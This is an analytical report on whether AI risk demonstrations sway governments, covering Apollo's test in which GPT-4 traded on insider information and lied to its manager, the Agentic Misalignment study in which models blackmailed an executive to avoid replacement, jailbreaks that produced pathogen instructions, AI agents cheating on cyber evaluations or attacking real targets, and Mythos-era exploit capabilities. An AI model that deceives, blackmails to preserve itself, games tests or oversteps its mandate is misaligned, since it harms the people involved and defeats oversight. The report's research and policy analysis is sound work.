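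The audience was too far away to see the worst effects. A secret American report found that radiation would have killed everyone on ships within a mile of the explosion. The second bomb, which went off underwater, contaminated the fleet so badly that four days later inspectors still could not safely spend any useful time at the centre of the target area. The government kept much of what it learned secret.

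Alexandrov's shrug is also poor evidence of what he thought, because he was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project and had good reason to look unimpressed. *Operation Crossroads at 70* (Wellerstein, 2016) uses Russian documents to trace what the Soviet government did with its observers' knowledge. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov wrote a 110-page report, which the security chief Lavrenty Beria summarised for Stalin. Meshcheryakov later helped plan the first Soviet nuclear test, for which his experience at Bikini was a qualification. The Soviet government evidently found the demonstration worth studying, whatever its observers said in public.

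A film of the tests made a stronger impression on diplomats who were in Paris to negotiate peace treaties. TIME reported that they left the cinema in silence, and a French newspaper described them as overwhelmed. The cameras had been much closer to the explosions than the observers were. The US government had also sent the film to Moscow, which did not comment. A Yugoslav newspaper accused Washington of threatening people with the bomb.

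### What a model can do and what it might do

Some AI demonstrations show what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. Others show what a model might do without being asked, such as deceive the person it works for. One genuine success is enough to prove an ability. Switching off the model's safeguards for the test matters little, because a thief who stole the model might do the same. But a single instance of bad behaviour is weak evidence of a tendency, since the testers may have provoked it. The audience also needs to know how often the behaviour occurs, what triggers it and whether it would occur outside the test.

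Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Security Institute, prepared demonstrations for the Bletchley summit in November 2023 on misuse, harm to society, loss of control and unpredictable progress. Unusually for such an event, officials from both the United States and China attended. One demonstration, by Apollo Research, tested how a model tends to behave. The researchers gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the job of trading shares for an invented firm that badly needed a good quarter. The model received a tip about a coming merger, along with a reminder that the firm did not allow insider trading. In most runs it bought the shares anyway, and then usually gave its manager a false reason. The researchers had put it under pressure to make money but had not told it to lie.

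Other organisers have aimed only at American politicians. On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought researchers from 14 universities to a congressional office building in Washington. The group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) describes how Representative Bill Foster and congressional staff tried AI tools that designed new viruses, faked people's voices and misrepresented where drones were. The group said it hoped to motivate Congress to pass legislation. Unlike the observers at Bikini, visitors could try the tools themselves, but a tool that proposes a new virus does not show whether the virus would work.

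The same gap affects a demonstration by CivAI, a nonprofit that has given about two dozen private showings to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app that got past the safeguards of two older models, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models then gave what looked like detailed instructions for making dangerous pathogens. Staff at one congressional office were shocked because an AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that safeguards prevented this.

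CivAI's founders say that independent biologists found the instructions largely correct. But the reporter could not check them, and a Google spokesperson said the company could not verify research it had not been able to review. Anthropic had tested whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet could help novices make such pathogens and concluded that the model fell below the company's threshold for danger. The demonstrations therefore gave the staff good reason to doubt the lobbyists' assurance, but much weaker reason to think that a novice could carry out the instructions. CivAI cannot publish the instructions to settle the question, so officials have to rely on experts CivAI chose.

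### The blackmail experiment

In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues extended the experiment in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They gave a model control of a company's email and a harmless goal, such as promoting American competitiveness. In the emails, the model found that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, and that he was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan.

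Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 percent of runs. The researchers tested 16 models from several companies, and most of the leading ones resorted to blackmail in a majority of runs, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, at 79 percent. Models hardly ever did so when they faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict with their goal. Explicitly telling Claude Opus 4 not to do such things lowered its rate to 37 percent. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

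A member of the company's alignment team later told the New Yorker that the exercise was meant to produce results vivid enough to describe to policymakers who had never thought about the problem. That aim gives a sceptic a fair reason to ask how much the researchers shaped the story to get their numbers, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong. The emails placed the threat and the means of blackmail close together in very little text, and the researchers deliberately removed most other options. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged these limits.

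### The December 2026 cyber test

On 1 December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a demonstration with much clearer measurements. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how three OpenAI models fared on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack by itself. The range, Zero Energy, imitated the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

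In earlier ranges, the designers left a weak route for models to find. In Zero Energy they left no such route and followed many standard defensive practices, so a model could get in only through flaws that the designers and reviewers had missed.

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
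| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compared passing a test with building one when they contrasted those five hours with the institute's five months of work. The cost is more informative, because a security consultant would charge far more than $168 for a single day, and an attacker could afford to try hundreds of networks at that price.

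Several conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They still had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold.

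Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access, so they could not look anything up or download tools. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no real users or cloud services, which gave the models less to search through but also fewer ways in. The institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that passes one test may be capable of more.

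If a model breaks in with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, it succeeds in all twelve with probability *p*^12, which is about 0.05 when *p* = 0.78. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy was therefore very probably above 78 percent. But all twelve runs were on the same network, so they are strong evidence that the model can reliably break into Zero Energy and much weaker evidence about how many real companies it could break into. To find that out, the institute would need to test it on many different networks, with people defending them.

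The institute reports that, to get in, both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. This matters because a model that only repeated known attacks would be easier to defend against. OpenAI classes a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had already put both Astra models in this class, and the institute concluded that its results supported the rating.

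Another tester, Irregular, reported consistent results. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the most difficult group. Progress on the institute's own ranges was also rapid. The AI Security Institute reports that a model first completed an easier, weakly defended range only in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

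British officials treated the December result as a practical warning. The National Cyber Security Centre's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argues that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. Officials could act on the cyber test more easily than on the blackmail experiment because they knew what was at risk and which defences to strengthen.

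### How sceptics can answer

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, argued that researchers studying deceptive AI models were making mistakes similar to those of researchers who tried to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers told striking stories, such as that of a chimpanzee who signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. But when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that it had mostly been copying its teachers. According to the paper, the AI researchers relied on anecdotes, often left out control conditions, and described models as if they had human motives.

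The blackmail experiment meets this standard fairly well, because Lynch and colleagues ran each scenario many times and compared it with versions that left out the threat to the model. The criticism applies better to how people retell the result, usually as a machine blackmailing an engineer to save its life. The experiment shows that certain conditions led many models to write a threatening email, but not that any model wanted to survive or how often such conditions arise in a real office.

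A knowledgeable sceptic can also explain almost any behaviour after the event. They might say that a model committed blackmail because its training data was full of stories about scheming machines and its instructions stressed a goal. This may well be right, but it is not much comfort, since the model still committed blackmail. The explanation would mean more if the sceptic had predicted the result. The people who built Zero Energy did predict how long the range would hold, but they were wrong. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, said they had expected it to hold for much longer.

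Sceptics can also doubt any of the International AI Safety Report's three conditions for loss of control: ability, tendency and opportunity. A successful cyberattack is good evidence for people who doubt the ability, and the blackmail experiment is at least relevant for people who doubt the tendency. Hardly any staged test can counter the view that nobody would give a dangerous system the opportunity, because the test takes place under supervision and ends safely.

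An accident at the AI Security Institute comes closer. The institute had been running seven models on two cyber ranges, 122 times in all, with internet access deliberately switched on. AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its list of publications. In one case Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that other people rely on. Nobody had written a story to prompt this behaviour, and it happened to professionals whose job was to test dangerous models. The setting was still unusual, because the institute had asked the models to attack other targets.

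### When a model knows it is a test

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 made threats in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that the situation seemed to be a test. Models may behave better when they recognise a test, in which case tests understate the danger. But what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour, and in other tests a model might play along with a dramatic story because it treats the story as fiction.

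Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but clues that they are tests are hard to remove. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent inside a supposedly sealed environment had worked out which organisation was testing it, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Tests of ability can also mislead, because a model might do badly on purpose or pass by cheating. In July 2026 the institute found cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers left behind, its score exaggerates its skill at hacking. Testers have to read what the model did, which takes time when a run lasts 15 hours. A successful break-in on Zero Energy is easier to trust than a score alone, partly because the institute also described how the models did it.

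### Could a rival repeat it?

Whoever stages a demonstration chooses the model, the target and which runs to publish. A rival government has reason to discount a company's alarming results, and it may also suspect a government institute of exaggerating to justify a policy or frighten a competitor. The best way to address these doubts is to let the rival repeat the test. Its own experts can then vary the conditions and look for tricks, and its officials can hear the result from people they already trust.

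A Chinese laboratory could not easily repeat the December test. It would need a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual safeguards, and OpenAI offers its more permissive version only to approved security users. It would also need Zero Energy, which the institute has good reason not to publish because it plans to test other companies' models with it. The institute is independent of OpenAI, but it belongs to the government of a close American ally, so Chinese officials may trust its findings less than British officials do.

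By contrast, anyone can repeat the blackmail experiment, because Anthropic published the code. Chinese researchers can run it on Chinese models without having to rely on Anthropic's account. They would still have to judge how well results from a fictional office apply to real ones.

A rival can also wait until its own models catch up and test those. In 2026 the AI Security Institute compared closed frontier models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap stays about the same, a Chinese laboratory could test an equally capable model of its own on its own network roughly half a year after an American one. The institute warned that the comparison may not predict how soon open models will match the most recent advances.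 The drawback of waiting is that the rival will have the dangerous ability itself by the time it confirms the danger.

National AI institutes now share evidence faster by testing models together, but mostly with institutes of friendly governments. Britain and the United States agreed to joint testing in April 2024, and later that year they examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2025 institutes from several countries published a joint exercise on AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. Such exercises help testers agree on methods, so that one country can interpret another's results. The institutes still depend on companies for access to models before release.

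China has not been a partner in this work, even when the model tested was Chinese. The international network of AI institutes began in 2024 without China, and none of the joint tests listed by the AI Security Institute includes a Chinese institute. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber ability. This may help officials in London and Washington agree about a Chinese model, but it does little to help Washington and Beijing agree about the danger. A Chinese official could even see the result as reassurance for the Americans that they are ahead.

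In a joint test with China, each side could run its own model, without handing it over, on a network that the other had designed, with observers from both countries present. A break-in that both sides watched together would be common knowledge. Either side might still hold back its best model, or worry that the other would learn too much from the test. American and Soviet officials had similar worries about measuring each other's nuclear explosions and took decades to agree to it. Wellerstein notes that after the Bikini tests, the United States did not invite Soviet observers to another of its nuclear tests until the late 1980s.

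## Do reports and demonstrations change decision-makers' minds?

Congressional staff were shocked when an AI app gave them instructions for making pathogens, but their reaction that day doesn't show what they believed a month later or whether they acted on it. Experiments that compare people randomly chosen to receive information with people who did not receive it are better at answering such questions. Few have involved politicians, and the most thorough of those was about local taxes.

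### Brazilian mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a 2016 convention in Brasília, attended by thousands of newly elected and re-elected Brazilian mayors. The researchers invited a random 881 of them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes, and did not invite another 937. At the session, a presenter went through studies in which such letters had raised tax payments. Interviewers telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

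About 32 percent of municipalities in the uninvited group used reminder letters. Attending the session raised this by 10.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.3, so the true effect could plausibly be between almost zero and about 21 points. Only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across all invited municipalities was roughly 4 points. Local tax officials also had more accurate beliefs about the letters afterward, though it was the mayors who had heard the evidence.

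In a companion experiment, 764 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They then saw the result of a study from another country. On average they moved their guess about a third of the way towards that result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the officials favoured results that confirmed their views. But the officials gave too little weight to a study's size. A Colombian study had 11 times as many participants as a Jamaican one, but by the researchers' measure they gave it only 1.8 times as much weight. If officials treat AI evidence similarly, one striking test may change their views almost as much as a large body of results.

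These findings are encouraging for people who write reports, because politicians took in research and some acted on it. But the letters were cheap, uncontroversial and likely to bring in money, whereas limits on frontier AI are expensive and disputed, and a government may see little point in adopting them alone. The mayors also heard about the letters from an organisation they trusted, and Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation without any research behind it would have worked as well.

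### What scientists agree on

Scientists write assessments to tell officials what experts think, hoping that officials will come to worry about the same things. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tried a one-sentence version of this on 10,527 people, including 449 in China and 362 in the United States. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A control group read that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

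| What people reported afterwards | Difference from the control group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Share of climate scientists who agree | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for more public action | 0.02 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations means the average person who read the message gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of the control group. The effect on beliefs about climate change was much smaller, and the effect on support for action may well be zero. A third group also read that 88 percent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis, but this extra sentence did not increase their worry or their support for action.

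Before seeing any message, the Chinese participants gave the lowest estimate of scientific agreement, 76 percent on average, while the Americans guessed 88.5 percent. The message raised estimates in every country, so it can at least bring people in rival countries closer to agreeing on what scientists think. However, most participants were unpaid volunteers recruited online and two-thirds had a university degree, so the samples did not represent the countries' populations. Participants also answered the final questions within minutes of reading the message.

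Experts disagree widely about the gravest dangers of AI, so writers can't report a consensus like the 97 percent of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming. An honest consensus message would have to cover something narrower, such as what current models can do in tests.

### Warnings about AI

Some critics think that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

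The warnings made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was 0.31 points on a ten-point scale, but after a correction for the number of tests, it could easily have been due to chance. The researchers found no consistent drop in concern about immediate harms. Participants considered these harms more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

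After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realised that answers to their question about capability might also reflect how likely people thought a catastrophe was. The difference matters because someone can accept that AI could cause a disaster and still think it almost certainly won't. The experiments also measured opinions just after people read the headlines, so they cannot show whether the effect lasted.

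Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for an advocacy foundation, argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They found that messages about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a warning can raise someone's estimate of a danger without making them want to act.

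### Legislators and officials

In late 2021, two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed all roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six messages at random (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control message only introduced the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30 percent compared with the control message, and expert information raised it by about the same amount.

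This experiment comes closest to comparing a report with a demonstration, but it tested a story in an email, which is much less than a live demonstration. It counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on a link, or registered for or attended a webinar, so the results show what caught their attention but not what they came to believe.

Local US politicians became more supportive of regulating AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to demonstrate danger, but officials could try it themselves. They also saw a year of heavy news coverage, and the survey cannot separate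 its effect from that of using ChatGPT.

The advocacy group ControlAI has briefed British politicians individually on the risk of extinction from AI and asked them to sign a statement calling for binding regulation. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an article posted by lgonza on an online forum, reports that 125 members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures had signed by May 2026. Of the politicians ControlAI met who were not already supporters, about 48.5 percent then signed. The article discloses that its two writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI. More importantly, there was no comparison group, and politicians who agree to a meeting on extinction may be unusually open to the idea.

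ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that members of parliament found it easier to get involved once they saw trusted colleagues doing so. This is plausible, because a public list of signatories shows each politician that others share the concern, which a private briefing cannot do.

In the United States, many national security specialists already seem to think the danger from AI is too high. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, asked practitioners to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe and to say how much risk they would accept. A majority gave an estimate at or above the level they would accept. The Institute for Security and Technology ran the survey, and its 111 respondents included current and former officials and military officers. They are much closer to national decisions than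 mayors or online volunteers. But 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the project.

The survey cannot show what convinced these specialists, but its foreword complains that their institutions have not acted on their judgement. Some respondents blamed a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*.

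### Learning from a description and from experience

An official who reads that a disaster is unlikely but possible may react differently from one who has worked for years without seeing one. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues studied this difference in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). They had 100 students in Haifa choose between gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of the students read the odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its payoffs before choosing one to play for money.

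One of the six choices resembled buying insurance. Students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average, because 10 percent of 32 is 3.2. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the certain loss, compared with only 28 percent of those who had learned by pressing buttons. Twelve of the 25 button-pressers had met the large loss less often than its odds implied, and all twelve took the gamble, as did six of the other thirteen.

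The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. Students who read the odds chose as if they gave rare events too much weight, while those who sampled chose as if they gave them too little. The samplers typically stopped after about 15 presses, and 78 percent of the time they had seen the rare event less often than its odds implied. They also relied more on what they had seen recently than on what they had seen earlier. Bad luck in sampling does not seem to explain the whole gap, since later experiments found some of it even among people who had seen every outcome.

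The stakes were a few cents, and Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of up to 20 percent as rare. But the sampling problem gets worse as events become rarer. If an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening in each independent trial, the probability of seeing no accident in 50 trials is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent.

| Accidents in 50 trials | Probability | Accident rate the trials suggest |
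|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 0% |
| One | 30.6% | 2% |
| Two or more | 8.9% | 4% or more |

Most observers would conclude that the activity was safer than it is, while the rest would think it at least twice as dangerous as it is. An observer would need 69 trials to have an even chance of seeing at least one accident, and about 300 to have a 95 percent chance.

Experience could also lead rival governments to different views of the danger. If two governments each watch 50 trials of their own and don't share the results, there is a 48 percent chance that exactly one of them sees an accident. That government would have good reason for alarm, and the other might suspect it of exaggerating.

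A long period without accidents is some evidence of safety. An official who thinks the accident rate is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.1 percent should put the probability of the lower rate at about 61 percent after 50 trials without an accident. Even this small shift assumes that the risk stays the same. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a good record with an old model may be weak evidence about a new one. Waiting to learn from experience is reasonable when accidents are small enough to recover from, but most governments that wait for evidence of a catastrophic risk will feel reassured until the catastrophe happens.

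Written warnings avoid this problem, but the students in Haifa read exact odds they had no reason to doubt, and nobody can give officials such odds for an AI catastrophe. A demonstration lets officials see a rare outcome without waiting for it to happen, but it doesn't show how often that outcome would happen outside the test.

### What nobody has tested

None of these studies compared a report with a demonstration, and none gave the same evidence about AI to officials of rival governments. Nor did any ask participants what they thought the other side believed, although common knowledge depends on those beliefs. Researchers could randomly assign retired American and Chinese officials to read an assessment, watch a demonstration, or do both in a group from both countries. Months later, they could ask all the officials what they think about the danger and what they think their counterparts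 believe about it.

Hjort and colleagues compare Brazilian mayors to heads of state, because voters elect them directly and they have considerable power over local policy. The comparison is useful for judging whether a busy politician will listen to research at all, but much weaker for decisions that depend on a rival. A mayor benefits from reminder letters whatever the next town does, while an American president who limits AI development has to consider whether China will do the same. The president may also get little credit at home, since voters tend to overlook preparedness.

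National leaders also hear from many people who want to change their minds, whereas most of the experiments gave participants one message and no reply from an opponent. British ministers, for example, had at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, according to the article on ControlAI.

Results from the public may also overstate how much a new warning would sway a senior official. In the climate experiment, the message had the largest effect on people who had not heard it before, and an official who deals with AI has probably heard the main warnings many times. But a leader with little technical knowledge may have more to learn than the specialists do. The evidence on leaders consists of individual cases, such as Khrushchev's memory of losing sleep after he learned the facts about nuclear weapons, which his own scientists had already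 tested by then.

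## What changed after Anthropic showed governments Claude Mythos Preview?

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to release it to the general public because it was so good at finding ways into computers. Three days later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was discussing the model with finance leaders. By the end of September the American and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. American officials linked several of these steps to the model. This is the strongest case so far of a demonstrated capability prompting governments to act, although both governments also had other reasons.

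### What the model could do

To break into a computer, an attacker must find a flaw in its software and then build an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview did both better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to look for security flaws in software. They put the model on an isolated computer with a program's source code and asked it to find a flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if it found one. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file so that the copies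 would not all find the same flaw, starting with the files that the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to exploit this flaw.

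The model's exploits were a bigger advance over earlier models. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Carlini and colleagues had not trained the model specifically for this work. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies' models were likely to gain it too.

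### Who could check the results

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix their systems before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also reported "ongoing discussions" with American officials about what the model could do in attack and defence. But according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*, the government's main civilian cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, still had no access later in April. Anthropic named no Chinese partner, and presented the model as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI.

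Outsiders could not check most of the findings, because software makers had repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. For some of the unrepaired flaws, Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the text has not changed since April. Until then, the hash shows only that Anthropic had written something. Security contractors also checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of cases. But Anthropic hired the contractors and sent them the flaws it had ranked as most severe, so the figure may not hold for the thousands of others.

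The repaired flaws are much easier to check. Anyone can read the source code of OpenBSD and FFmpeg, so an engineer in Beijing can look up the old version and see the mistake. That is an advantage over a test on a private network, which a rival cannot inspect. The engineer would still have to take Anthropic's word that Mythos Preview found the flaw without help.

Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of an attack on a weakly defended cyber range, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The range had no penalty for setting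 off alarms, and the institute could not say how the model would do against strong defences.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the model's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of exploit-building, and put the model about seven months ahead of the recent trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI also found that commentators who argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was just as good had often relied on results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, or on tests too easy to show a difference between the two models.

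The evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws is weaker. At 21 large organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if that much had been spent on running them. In curl, a widely used and heavily inspected piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though the maintainers had already used other AI tools on the code. The model was still a real advance, chiefly because it could turn flaws into attacks. Much of the outside evidence for this appeared only after the American government had begun to react.

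### Washington changes course

The White House had published a plan for AI legislation on 20 March that would leave American companies largely unregulated so that they could stay ahead of Chinese ones. On 10 April Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily gathered finance leaders to discuss what Mythos Preview could do to the banking system. The May newspaper report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* describes Bessent as "spooked" after meeting the banks, and reports that he then advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release.

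On 17 April administration officials met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Relations had been hostile because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. GZERO Media reports that the White House sounded much friendlier after the meeting, possibly because it wanted the model for itself. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic spying, was soon using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

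By early May the White House was considering an executive order to create a working group on AI oversight. The options included a formal government review of new models. On his first day back in office, President Trump had cancelled a Biden administration order that asked companies for safety test results before a release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes the reversal and reports that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to Mythos Preview from about 50 companies to 120. In the same week, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's testing centre early access to their models.

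Sources at leading AI firms told Axios that the laboratories saw partnership with the government as a way to avoid harsher measures (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, and that view largely prevailed. Trump's order of 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before a general release. The draft had reportedly specified 90 days until companies lobbied against it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). One legal critic thought the order took the right approach but didn't go far enough, because nobody had to comply.

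Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took a far more forceful step. It used export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, and Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers. It said officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but disputed that one narrow weakness justified recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concern with the White House.

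On 26 June the government let a selected group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions altogether. Fable 5 was back on general sale the next day. While the restrictions were in place, cyber defenders in allied countries lost a tool they had been using to repair their systems. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks to get access, lost it within days of getting it.

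As written, the June directive would have left Americans free to use both models. It mainly aimed to keep them from other countries, which is different from preventing harm. Critics also blamed Anthropic. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" had caused the restriction. But two days earlier, Amodei had called for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, which would have given the government a procedure to follow instead of issuing an emergency order.

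### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had met to discuss AI before, in Geneva in May 2024. According to four people who attended, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to American limits on chip exports. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap". He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but it showed little interest until the spring of 2026.

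A Treasury official told reporters that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and that the two sides would discuss threats from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, by a participant in unofficial US-China talks, dates the statement to 24 April. American officials said before the trip that shared alarm over Mythos had prompted quiet discussions, already under way, about an emergency channel.

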